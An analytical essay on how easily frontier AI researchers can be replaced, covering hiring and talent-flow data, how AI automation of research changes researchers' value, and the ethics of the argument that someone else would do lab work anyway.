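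ByteDance's search for a research chief suggests that employers care about experience training large language models. Zhu Wenjia, the previous head of its AI group, was an accomplished engineer, but he had worked mainly on search, recommendation and advertising and had never trained such a model. ByteDance replaced him with Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who had worked on Gemini. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, took eight months to persuade Wu.

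Some scarce skills don't depend on compute. Naveen Rao, then head of AI at the data company Databricks, told The Verge in 2024 that the pool of people who could build and manage the infrastructure was growing, but that top researchers were still hard to find. He compared the search to looking for another LeBron James, the basketball star. If Rao is right, more training runs would eventually produce plenty of people who can run the infrastructure, but not necessarily more people with the best ideas about what to run on it.

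### Where newcomers come from

Frontier labs rarely publish how many people apply for each research post, what share they accept or how long a vacancy lasts. The same is largely true of their fellowships. The closest public figure comes from Google, which said that candidates accepted more than 90 per cent of its AI job offers. At that rate, a lab would need to make about ten offers to hire nine people, so a refusal is a minor inconvenience. But the few people every lab wants probably refuse far more often.

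Elite researchers may be hard to replace even when a lab has many applicants. One Chinese recruiter told Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) that a search of a hiring site finds thousands of ordinary programmers but fewer than ten people suited to work on large models. The people labs want most don't advertise themselves, so recruiters look for them in the author lists of conference papers.

Universities are one source of experienced people. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired more than 80 professors from American universities in the past few years, according to a count by The Atlantic cited in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168. Some came from mathematics, physics, economics or philosophy. These hires enlarge the pool of researchers labs can draw on now, but professors also train doctoral students, so universities may produce fewer new researchers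 later.

Labs also train people themselves. Fortune reported that OpenAI was spending millions on this in 2025. At Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever has mostly hired little-known technologists whom he can mentor. Jin and Hagey add that the company discourages its staff from naming it on LinkedIn, partly so that rivals can't find them.

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a lab can reach the frontier without hiring established stars. In a 2025 study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had some experience at American institutions, but most of them had returned to China. Few Western recruiters would have counted these people among the world's leading AI researchers before DeepSeek released its R1 model, which suggests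 that estimates of the talent pool miss many able people.

DeepSeek's young researchers could also get experience that most of their classmates could not, because the hedge fund that owns the company had bought thousands of AI chips before founding it. Many able people were available, but they needed an employer with chips to become experts. DeepSeek evidently expects to find more able people, since it announced in June 2026 that it would at least double every department, according to IT168.

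The fastest newcomers reach the top in about three years. Zhao had been at OpenAI for that long when Meta made him chief scientist, and Chinese specialists with three to five years' experience already earn more than $1 million a year. Many people with the same experience never lead anything. Still, if labs keep giving beginners responsible work, such fast progress limits how long a shortage of experienced people can last. But a newcomer who won't be ready until 2029 is a poor replacement for someone who declines a job this year.

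### Some labs can replace people more easily

The effect of declining a job also depends on which lab made the offer. According to Field, a 2025 report by the data company SignalFire found that 80 per cent of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way.

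Researchers have continued to move between frontier labs. About 50 researchers and engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic or Meta in the year to August 2026, according to IT168. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI among Anthropic's recruits. So when someone turns down a job at Anthropic, experienced people at several other labs would like to take it.

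The broadest data on such moves come from *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, published in October 2026. Li, Zheng and colleagues started with a database of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They searched job titles and descriptions for AI-related terms, then counted how many people left AI jobs at one company for a job at another between 2010 and 2022, with separate counts for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

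Between 2010 and 2022, the share of people leaving AI jobs for another company who went to the top tenth of recruiting companies rose from 55.8 to 73.0 per cent. The share for other jobs stayed near 83 per cent, so AI hiring became much more concentrated but remained less concentrated than hiring in the rest of the labour market.

In the model that Li and colleagues fitted to the American data, a company that had hired twice as many AI workers as another would attract about 2.06 times as many new ones. For other workers, the figure was about 1.95. The difference is small, but it means that an early lead in hiring AI workers tended to grow, while a lead in hiring other workers tended to shrink.

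Even so, about 27 per cent of the American companies at the centre of the AI network dropped out of that group each year, compared with about 10 per cent for other jobs. A lab that is popular today may struggle to replace people in a few years, as Google did in 2026.

These results are only a rough guide to frontier labs. The data end in 2022, before most of the bidding for researchers, and cover anyone with an AI-related job, including staff at Walmart and JPMorgan Chase. They also leave out moves between the three regions. The paper counts people but doesn't measure their ability, so it can show that leading companies attract plenty of recruits, but not that those recruits are as good as the people who declined offers.

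### Four kinds of post

Safety posts are probably easier to fill than senior pretraining posts, because much safety research uses existing models and so doesn't require experience of huge training runs. Fellowships such as the independent MATS programme and Anthropic's own scheme prepare newcomers for this work. The Brookings commentary claims that when people resign from labs because they can't change a company's direction, others take their place, "often with similar ideas", but it offers no evidence. If the people most worried about a lab refuse to work there, their replacements may be just as skilled but less willing to object when the lab takes a risk. That difference could matter more than anything else they do in the job, but a comparison of research ability wouldn't capture it.

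The table gives a best guess for each kind of post at a large, well-funded lab. The delays are estimates based on the cases above and on IT168's report that Meta hired eight OpenAI researchers in two weeks. A smaller lab would usually wait longer.

| Post | Likely replacement | Likely delay | Where the replacement comes from | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research leader | Someone who has already helped to lead work on a frontier model | None if a deputy takes over; up to eight months or more for an outsider | The same lab or a rival | Moderate: several named cases, but no measure of how well the replacement did |
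| Experienced specialist | Someone who has done similar work on another lab's models | Two weeks to several months | Mostly rival labs | Moderate: many reported moves, but few details of who replaced whom |
| Ordinary technical staff | Another strong applicant, often with less experience of AI | A few weeks to three months | Other technology companies and universities | Weak: high acceptance of offers at Google, but no figures on applicants or vacancies |
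| Safety researcher | Someone of similar skill, possibly less inclined to challenge the lab | One to six months | Fellowships, universities and other labs | Very weak: mostly reasoning, with few documented cases |

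## Does AI that does research make people easier to replace?

AI models now write most of the code at the leading labs and run some of the experiments, so if a researcher declines a post, the models could do part of the work that person would have done. But the same models let one person direct far more work than before, which could make a few people harder to replace.

### How much of the work AI does

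The most detailed account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which concerns recursive self-improvement, or AI that designs and trains its own successors. In May 2026 Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems, up from low single digits before February 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

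According to Nolan, Anthropic says in its share prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The prospectus gives no percentages. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, since the prospectus warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

At Google DeepMind, AI wrote 91.3 per cent of code changes by September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, but only 11.9 per cent of changes went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1 per cent, people set the direction, corrected the AI several times or rewrote important parts themselves. That figure doesn't measure how much people contributed, because a change that took three short instructions counts the same as one that an engineer largely rewrote. Across Google,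 AI generates 75 per cent of new code, up from 50 per cent in autumn 2025, and people review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

AI writing most of the code has not necessarily made research much faster. In October 2026, Google reported finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development. But on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model. Such help could be valuable without measurably shortening the whole process. He was also explaining four quick releases, while the October report dealt with the first.

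*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The statement does not show how much of the research was being done by AI by July.

### How AI could shrink the gap

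Suppose one researcher produces 100 units of progress a year and the runner-up produces 80. AI then takes over nine-tenths of the job and produces 90 units a year with either of them. The first researcher's remaining tenth adds 10 units and the runner-up's adds 8, for totals of 100 and 98. Replacing the first researcher with the runner-up now loses 2 units a year instead of 20.

AI that does research most plausibly makes people easier to replace on tasks with a fixed goal and a clear score. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 its best model achieved about a threefold speed-up on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was achieving about 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and they don't carry over to real training runs. But if one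 engineer can reach fourfold in a day and another fivefold, the difference matters little to a lab whose AI reaches 52-fold.

AI has made less progress on research taste. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a wrong turn. It gave various models the work up to that point and prompted them to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

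An AI adviser of this kind can improve on many bad decisions but few good ones, so it should help the runner-up more than the first choice if the runner-up makes more mistakes. But nobody knows at the time which decisions are mistakes. A researcher who always followed the AI would throw away good ideas along with bad ones, so knowing when to overrule it becomes part of research taste.

### How AI could widen it

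The first calculation left out the extra work that researchers can direct with the time they save. Suppose a research leader's choices make a team 5 per cent more productive than the runner-up's would. If the team has ten assistants who would each produce 100 units a year under the runner-up, the leader adds 50 units a year. If it has 1,000 AI agents of the same ability, the leader adds 5,000.

A lab could in principle run far more agents than that. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent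 of about 20 million researchers. The range allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

But agents also need chips for their experiments. A lab with 100 times as many agents but the same research compute cannot run 100 times as many experiments of the same size. The share of experiments that each person chooses is then what matters, and these shares cannot all rise at once.

Suppose 1,000 researchers each choose 0.1 per cent of a lab's experiments. AI then takes over the practical work, and the lab leaves the choices to 100 of them, who now choose 1 per cent each. On the earlier estimates of how much research taste varies, replacing one of these 100 with a runner-up would reduce the lab's results by 0.4 per cent, up from 0.04 per cent, making them ten times as hard to replace. The other 900 would become much easier to replace, because they no longer choose experiments and their taste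 makes no difference.

People can also become more important when AI speeds up the rest of the work and their part becomes the slowest. Suppose a project needs 90 days of coding and testing and 10 days of a researcher's judgement, and a replacement would need 12 days for the judgement. The project takes 100 days with the first researcher and 102 with the replacement, a difference of 2 per cent. If AI cuts the coding and testing to almost nothing, the project takes about 10 days with the first researcher and 12 with the replacement, a difference of about 20 per cent.

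Anthropic has already run into a bottleneck of this kind. Its AI writes code faster than people can review it, and its staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, with a share that only people can do and that shrinks as AI improves. In such a model, the tasks left to people can slow down all the rest, but only until AI can do them too. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

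### What people supplied in one project

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which AI agents did nearly all the research on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two average Anthropic employees cost roughly $49,000 a week, based on the company's third-quarter accounts.

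The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. People chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. Those two decisions determined whether the agents' work was worth doing, since a badly designed score would have had them spend 800 hours on the wrong goal. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so even a good score on a small version of the problem was an imperfect guide.

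The project is evidence that people still set the direction, but weaker evidence that only elite researchers can do so. Many safety researchers would probably have suggested the same problem. If so, Anthropic needed someone competent to choose it but could easily have replaced the person who did.

Anthropic doubts that this human role will protect researchers for long. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI does well. It also suggests that AI may acquire research taste, as it has other skills it once lacked. The multiplication argument would then fail, because a lab could run as many copies of the best AI research director as it could afford.

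### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

How much a lab gains from AI researchers, or loses when a human one leaves, depends on whether thinking can take the place of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, and labs respond by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. A taxi company that needs one driver for every car has an elasticity of zero, because extra drivers are no use without extra cars. Inputs are called substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

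The table shows the standard formula's results for a lab whose compute stays fixed while its research labour grows, whether from people or AI. Labour and compute have equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with twice the labour | Research output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.33-fold | 1.98-fold |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 10-fold |
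| 2.58 | 1.47-fold | 35-fold |

Most of these elasticities give similar results when labour doubles, but when AI multiplies labour by 100, the lab could gain almost nothing or be transformed, depending on the elasticity.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one lab in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the labs used much more of it per employee. Assuming that what researchers need is compute itself, the estimated elasticity is 2.58. On that estimate, people and compute are strong substitutes, because when wages double relative to compute prices, a lab uses six times as much compute per person.

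Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but those models come to need 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. In the data, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, but the labs did not use more people per experiment, as they would have if people could take the place of experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that research needs people and large experiments together, and that more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

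The first version is therefore closer to the truth if tests on small models reliably predict what will happen in large ones, and the second is closer if many ideas behave differently at scale.

The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each lab used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the lab used for training. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a lab could run, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Their employee counts include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

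The evidence for substitution is also weaker than 2.58 suggests. The estimate fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. Neither result is clearly different from 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements.

No better estimate has replaced Whitfill and Wu's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with seven other researchers in September 2026, calls their findings inconclusive and cites no later estimate. It proposes that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would indicate how replaceable researchers are, because a manager who would gain nothing from twice as many researchers would lose little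 progress if one left.

### Losing one researcher when compute is the limit

Imagine a lab with 1,000 equally good researchers and a fixed amount of compute. If the elasticity is 2.58 and labour and compute have equal weight, losing one researcher reduces research output by about 0.05 per cent, and a few more AI agents could make up the loss. If the elasticity is zero and compute is the limit, the lab loses no output, because the other 999 researchers can still run every experiment the lab has compute for.

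However, Whitfill and Wu's model leaves out differences in skill between researchers. It does include a number for how much a lab can learn from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size accurately predict the full-size result, the same chips can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this number as fixed, but a researcher who is unusually good at designing experiments could raise it.

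| Who leaves | Elasticity of 2.58 | Elasticity of zero, with compute the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 equal researchers | Output falls by about 0.05%; slightly more AI labour makes up for it | No loss |
| Someone who made every experiment 1% more informative | Output falls by about 0.5%; 1% more labour makes up for it | Output falls by 1%; more labour of the ordinary kind does not help |

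Scarce compute therefore makes most researchers easier to replace but the best designers of experiments harder to replace. At a lab with a large research budget, even the 1 per cent improvement in the last cell would justify a very large pay package. But few people could affect every experiment at a lab. Someone who improved a hundredth of the experiments by 1 per cent would add only 0.01 per cent overall.

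An advance can also help a lab a second time by improving the AI that does later research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates what it would take for this effect to become self-sustaining, so that AI progress kept accelerating without more people or chips. Each one-point rise on an index of model capability would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that time, as they estimated, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent.

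On the same assumptions, a method that makes training 1 per cent more efficient raises research effort by a further 0.6 per cent through better AI. A lab that loses the person who would have found the method therefore misses out on more than the direct 1 per cent, though the extra effect shrinks with each round. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would make the effect smaller, but the value of each point has been rising.

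### Will researchers lose their bargaining power?

Some researchers expect AI to make them easier to replace. They told Axios in July 2026 that time was running out for their expertise to command a premium, because AI may automate more of the work of improving models. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, said that clients with large shareholdings often ask what will happen if their luck changes. Top researchers also said they cared about access to computing power, which makes good research taste valuable when agents do the rest of the work.

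Pay and hiring had not visibly declined by late 2026. Anthropic's average staff cost and the offers that Chinese recruiters described were both above $1 million a year, and Anthropic was reportedly hiring Andrew Tulloch. Lilian Weng's reported job at OpenAI was to work on recursive self-improvement, so for now the effort to automate research is a reason to hire researchers.

These figures might not show the start of a decline. Anthropic's average covers all its staff, and part of the 2026 cost comes from share awards agreed in earlier years. Pay for the best researchers could also keep rising while labs hire fewer beginners.

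*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a different indicator, the share of research spending that goes to compute. This share should rise as AI takes over human work. Anthropic's compute spending roughly doubled relative to its staff costs between the first half and the third quarter of 2026, but much of that compute was used to serve customers rather than for research.

Labs could pay researchers highly today whether AI will make them easier or harder to replace. Suppose a researcher's advantage over a replacement is worth 20 units this year. Over four years, the advantage is worth 80 units in total if it stays the same, 37.5 if it halves each year and 300 if it doubles each year. A lab that pays for each year separately would offer the same salary now in all three cases, because the first year's work is worth the same. The amounts labs guarantee for later years would be better evidence,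 because a lab that expected the advantage to disappear would have little reason to promise much for the fourth year.

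## Does the evidence support the argument that someone else would do the work?

Some people who build frontier AI fear that it could be catastrophic, and one reason they give for staying is that the work would go on without them. Jacob Coxon pretrained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and left the industry in September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). In a TIME interview that The Bhutanese reprinted, he described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among his colleagues. He said they had accepted that the race was happening, so they focused on trying to make their own work as safe as possible. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon left the industry, knows safety researchers who feel trapped. Benton writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that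 if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

Written out in full, the argument that someone else would do the work has three premises and two conclusions:

1. If the candidate declines, the lab will fill the post.
2. The replacement will do the work about as well.
3. Nothing else of importance will change.
4. So accepting the post makes little difference.
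5. So it is permissible to accept it.

Only people who think the work is harmful, or might be, need this argument.

### Does the lab fill the post?

Labs nearly always find someone for a role that must be filled. Meta found an experienced chief scientist even though several people apparently turned the job down, and ByteDance found a research chief after eight months.

The premise that someone else would do the work is weaker for researchers whom a lab would hire whenever it found them, because the number of jobs isn't fixed. Anthropic, for example, gained nearly seven employees a day between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If money or managers' time limits that growth, the lab soon gives a job that one person turns down to someone else, but if it can't find enough good people, it ends up one person short. Money is probably the limit for ordinary engineers, and the supply of good people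 is probably the limit for pretraining specialists. The premise is therefore weaker for a specialist than for an ordinary engineer or a chief scientist.

A lab may fill the post by hiring from another lab, which then has a vacancy of its own. The field loses nothing only if this chain of moves ends with someone new and equally good entering the field.

### Does the replacement do as well?

If "about as well" refers to skill, the premise usually holds in percentage terms. An engineer who is one of many hires could be replaced by someone nearly as good. On the rough estimates available, even a research leader who directs a tenth of a lab's experiments might improve the lab's results by only 3.6 per cent compared with the runner-up. The premise is weaker for people already in the job, as Coxon and Benton were, because colleagues come to depend on them.

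The researchers Benton describes expect their replacements to care less about safety, so they don't really accept this premise. Their argument resembles the one about George, whom Williams imagined being offered a job in a chemical and biological warfare laboratory. They claim that staying does some good, whereas the original argument is only that staying does no harm. People often treat the two as one argument, but both can be sound only if the replacement would be equally skilled and less careful.

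Opponents of lab work reply that "better me than someone careless" holds only if the person is no better than the replacement at advancing capabilities, actually makes the lab safer, and has nothing more useful to do elsewhere. The first condition is doubtful for anyone a lab chose from many candidates for being good at the job. The second is also hard to meet. Brookings notes that a single employee probably can't stop the release of a risky model, because the company's leaders control the budget.

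### Does nothing else change?

This is the least plausible of the three premises, because whichever of the candidate and the replacement doesn't take the job will do something else. Benton was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives two examples of people who left OpenAI. Jade Leung, who led its governance work, is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. These examples show what people can do after leaving, but they are success stories chosen by an organisation that gives career advice, so they aren't evidence of what leavers usually do.

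Refusing to do the work can also have effects beyond leaving it to someone else. Coxon's post announcing his resignation had more than 115 million views within a day or so, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Another pretraining specialist could take over Coxon's work, but would not have drawn this reaction by doing so.

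The impact of Coxon's warning may be hard to repeat. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, with much less effect. A journalist also told Fortune (2026) that Coxon revealed no secret wrongdoing. People listened to him partly because he had worked at both companies, so his case somewhat supports joining a lab as well as leaving one.

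The effect on rival labs is harder to predict. 80,000 Hours notes that progress at one company may speed up the others, by leaking to them or making them race harder. But a company that hires more people and buys more chips leaves fewer of both for its competitors.

### Three people with offers

To get a sense of the sizes involved, suppose a research leader, an experienced specialist and an ordinary engineer each have a two-year offer from a lab that produces a fifth of all frontier progress, and each would otherwise leave frontier work. The ranges in the first four rows are assumptions, though the vacancies roughly follow the earlier estimates for each kind of post.

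| | Research leader | Specialist | Ordinary engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the lab's progress that comes from this person's work | 2–10% | 0.1–1% | 0.01–0.05% |
| How much less the replacement would produce | 5–15% | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| How long the post would stand empty | 0–8 months | 2 weeks to 4 months | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| Share of the person's work that the field would not make up | 10–50% | 20–80% | 25–100% |
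| **Progress the lab loses over two years** | **18 hours to 32 days** | **1 hour to 2.4 days** | **3 minutes to 2 hours** |
| **Progress the field loses over two years** | **7 hours to 7 days** | **40 minutes to 28 hours** | **5 minutes to 1.8 hours** |

The lab's loss is the person's share of its progress times the sum of the time the post is empty and the replacement's shortfall over the remaining time. For the leader, the high estimate is 10% × (8 months + 15% of 16 months), or about 32 days. The field's loss is the person's share of the lab's progress, times one-fifth, times the fraction that nobody else makes up, times two years. That fraction is smallest for the leader because rivals would find many of the same ideas. An engineer's work is more labour than discovery, so the field recovers it only if it gains another worker.

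More than three-quarters of the 32 days lost with the leader comes from the eight-month vacancy. If an equally good runner-up, or a deputy within the assumed range, took over immediately, the lab would lose at most 11 days. For the specialist, half of the highest loss comes from the vacancy. How fast a lab can hire may therefore matter as much as how good the replacement is.

The only published figure comparable to these comes from the adviser who estimated that one more capabilities researcher would make up a 6,000th of the field. If nobody replaced that researcher, their work over two years would account for about three hours of progress, somewhat more than the engineer's highest figure.

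The high end of each estimate of the field's loss is at least twenty times the low end, which supports 80,000 Hours' view that replaceability is "usually too hard to model" to carry much weight in a decision. But the ranges for the leader and the engineer don't overlap. On these assumptions, the field loses at least four times as much progress when a research leader leaves it as when an engineer does. If any of the three joined a rival instead, the field would lose little or nothing.

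### A few minutes may matter

Even the leader in the example changes the field's schedule by a week at most. Whether this means that accepting makes little difference depends on what is at stake. Suppose that one more year of preparation would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. If the benefit were spread evenly over the year, each hour of delay would save about 9,000 lives on average. A delay of five minutes, the engineer's lowest figure, would save about 800.

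The one percentage point is invented, and an hour's delay may do much less than a proportional share of the good a year's delay would do. Someone who thinks moving faster is safer would reverse the sign. But nobody who accepts a risk of 10 per cent can dismiss their own contribution just because it is a tiny part of the total. By the same reasoning, small contributions to safety are valuable, so people who join labs to do safety work can equally use this argument.

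### The moral premise

Even if accepting a job makes no difference, it doesn't follow that accepting it is permissible. Suppose a thief takes an unlocked bicycle that another thief would have taken a minute later. The owner is no worse off, yet few people would call the theft permissible. The last step of the argument therefore requires a further premise, such as "it is permissible to do something harmful if the same harm would happen anyway". Facts about vacancies, runners-up or rates of progress can't establish that premise.

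Many people reject this premise. 80,000 Hours says there is a "strong common-sense moral case" against doing work you believe is harmful, even if it would get done anyway. Williams invented George to argue that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. On his view, George could reasonably refuse the job even though a keener chemist would take it.

Even for people who judge actions only by their results, the argument that someone else would do the work doesn't by itself justify taking the job. On the strictest version of that view, a person should do whatever has the best results, so a researcher who could do useful safety work elsewhere would be wrong to take a job that makes no difference.

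In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about the risk of AI seeking power, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks its direct benefits don't currently justify that risk, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is that somebody else may build it anyway. He also warns against bad versions of this reasoning, in which people add that they "want to be part of the action".

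Carlsmith judges the job separately from the company. In general, he says, someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to strengthen whatever it does, but a particular job may have the opposite effect. Even then, taking it might break a moral rule, or a policy that the person would want everyone in a similar position to follow. He joined Anthropic because he thought it probably did more good than harm and believed he was especially well placed to help design the character of its AI.

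Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, reaches a different conclusion in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He grants that there are "real reasons to continue", chiefly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough. He also rejects the claims that America must beat China and that each company must beat the others. He admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Bengio has an interest in the answer because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe AI and is recruiting researchers, but his interest is much smaller than that of a lab employee with millions in shares.

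80,000 Hours gives the least uniform advice. It thinks a lab job is the best option for some people and extremely harmful for others. It favours jobs in safety, governance and security, and advises against most others unless the person really trusts the company's leaders. It also tells people to be financially and psychologically ready to quit.

### Paid as irreplaceable

A researcher can consistently accept $50 million a year for being hard to replace and argue that someone else would do the same work, if the pay reflects what the lab would lose without them and the argument is about what the field would lose. An advantage worth $100 million a year to a very large lab may bring progress forward by less than two days, and rivals might soon have found the same improvements. The lab could therefore struggle to replace the researcher even if AI would arrive at about the same time without them.

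Researchers who make this argument can't claim that the lab would immediately get an equally good replacement, unless they think it is overpaying them or paying for something other than their work. They also can't rely on the fact that a rival would hire them, because that shows only that refusing this particular job would change little, not that leaving the field would change little.

Researchers also have to use the same estimate of their impact for benefits and harms. A researcher who claims to bring medical breakthroughs a month closer can't also claim to bring the dangers only a few hours closer. A large pay package gives researchers a strong motive to believe the excuse that someone else would do the work, so they should want better evidence for it than they would if the job paid an ordinary salary.

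### Joining for safety

Joining a lab to make it safer only helps much if the person hired would do much more good than whoever would otherwise get the job. The argument that someone else would do the capabilities work anyway assumes that the replacement would be nearly as effective. Someone who does both kinds of work, or who takes a capabilities job in the hope of influencing the lab, therefore has to believe that they are hard to replace in making the lab safer but easy to replace in advancing capabilities.

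Both can be true, because they concern different abilities. Suppose a researcher would produce 100 units of capabilities work a year and 20 of safety work, while the replacement would produce 98 and 5. If the researcher takes the job, the lab produces 2 more units of capabilities work and 15 more of safety work than it would have with the replacement. Ignoring effects outside the lab, taking the job would do good as long as each unit of safety work offset more than 0.13 units of capabilities work.

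But the replacement is now free to work elsewhere, which few people consider when they argue that they are better than a careless replacement. If the replacement adds 40 units of capabilities work at another lab, the field gains 42 units of capabilities work and 15 of safety work, so each unit of safety work has to make up for 2.8 units of capabilities work. The researcher also has to count what they would have done if they had not taken the job.

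A person who would add little to capabilities work beyond what a replacement would, but much more to safety, is most plausibly an engineer of ordinary skill and unusual concern about safety. An elite researcher is least likely to fit this description, because the lab wants them precisely for being much better at capabilities work than a replacement. 80,000 Hours observes that criticism carries far more weight when it comes from a high performer, so a researcher may gain influence over safety only by being very good at the work they worry about.

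The gap in concern for safety between a researcher and their replacement also depends on the lab. Carlsmith acknowledges a worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care most about AI safety. If so, when one such person declines a job there, another would probably take it, and the gap would be small. The gap would be larger at a lab with few safety-minded applicants, but its managers may be less willing to listen. Someone who works only on safety doesn't need the excuse that others would do the capabilities work anyway, unless the safety work also makes the lab's products more useful, as training models to follow human preferences did.

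The deeper disagreement is about whether safety work at labs can succeed. Opponents of all lab work think no lab is on course to make superhuman AI safe, so what matters most is having more time, and anything that helps a lab leaves less of it. Their critics reply that whoever builds such AI will need people who know how to make it safe, and that raising the odds of success even slightly would be an extraordinary achievement for one person. Someone has good reason to join a safety team if they give the labs' methods a fair chance of working, but little reason if they give them almost none, even if the replacement gap is large.

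### What if many people refuse?

Everything so far concerns one person deciding alone, but the argument that someone else would do the work holds only while enough other people are willing to do it. Suppose 300 people have the experience to fill the 100 leading roles in the world's largest training runs. If one person in those roles refuses, 200 others are available. If 200 of the 300 refuse, the remaining 100 can still fill every role. If 250 refuse, 50 roles go to beginners or stay empty, even though each of the 250 could truthfully have said, before anyone refused, that their own refusal would change nothing.

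The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and the victim would have died if only one had fired. Neither gunman alone changed the outcome, but together they killed someone. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On that view, a researcher should consider the combined effects of lab researchers' work as well as what would change if one of them left.

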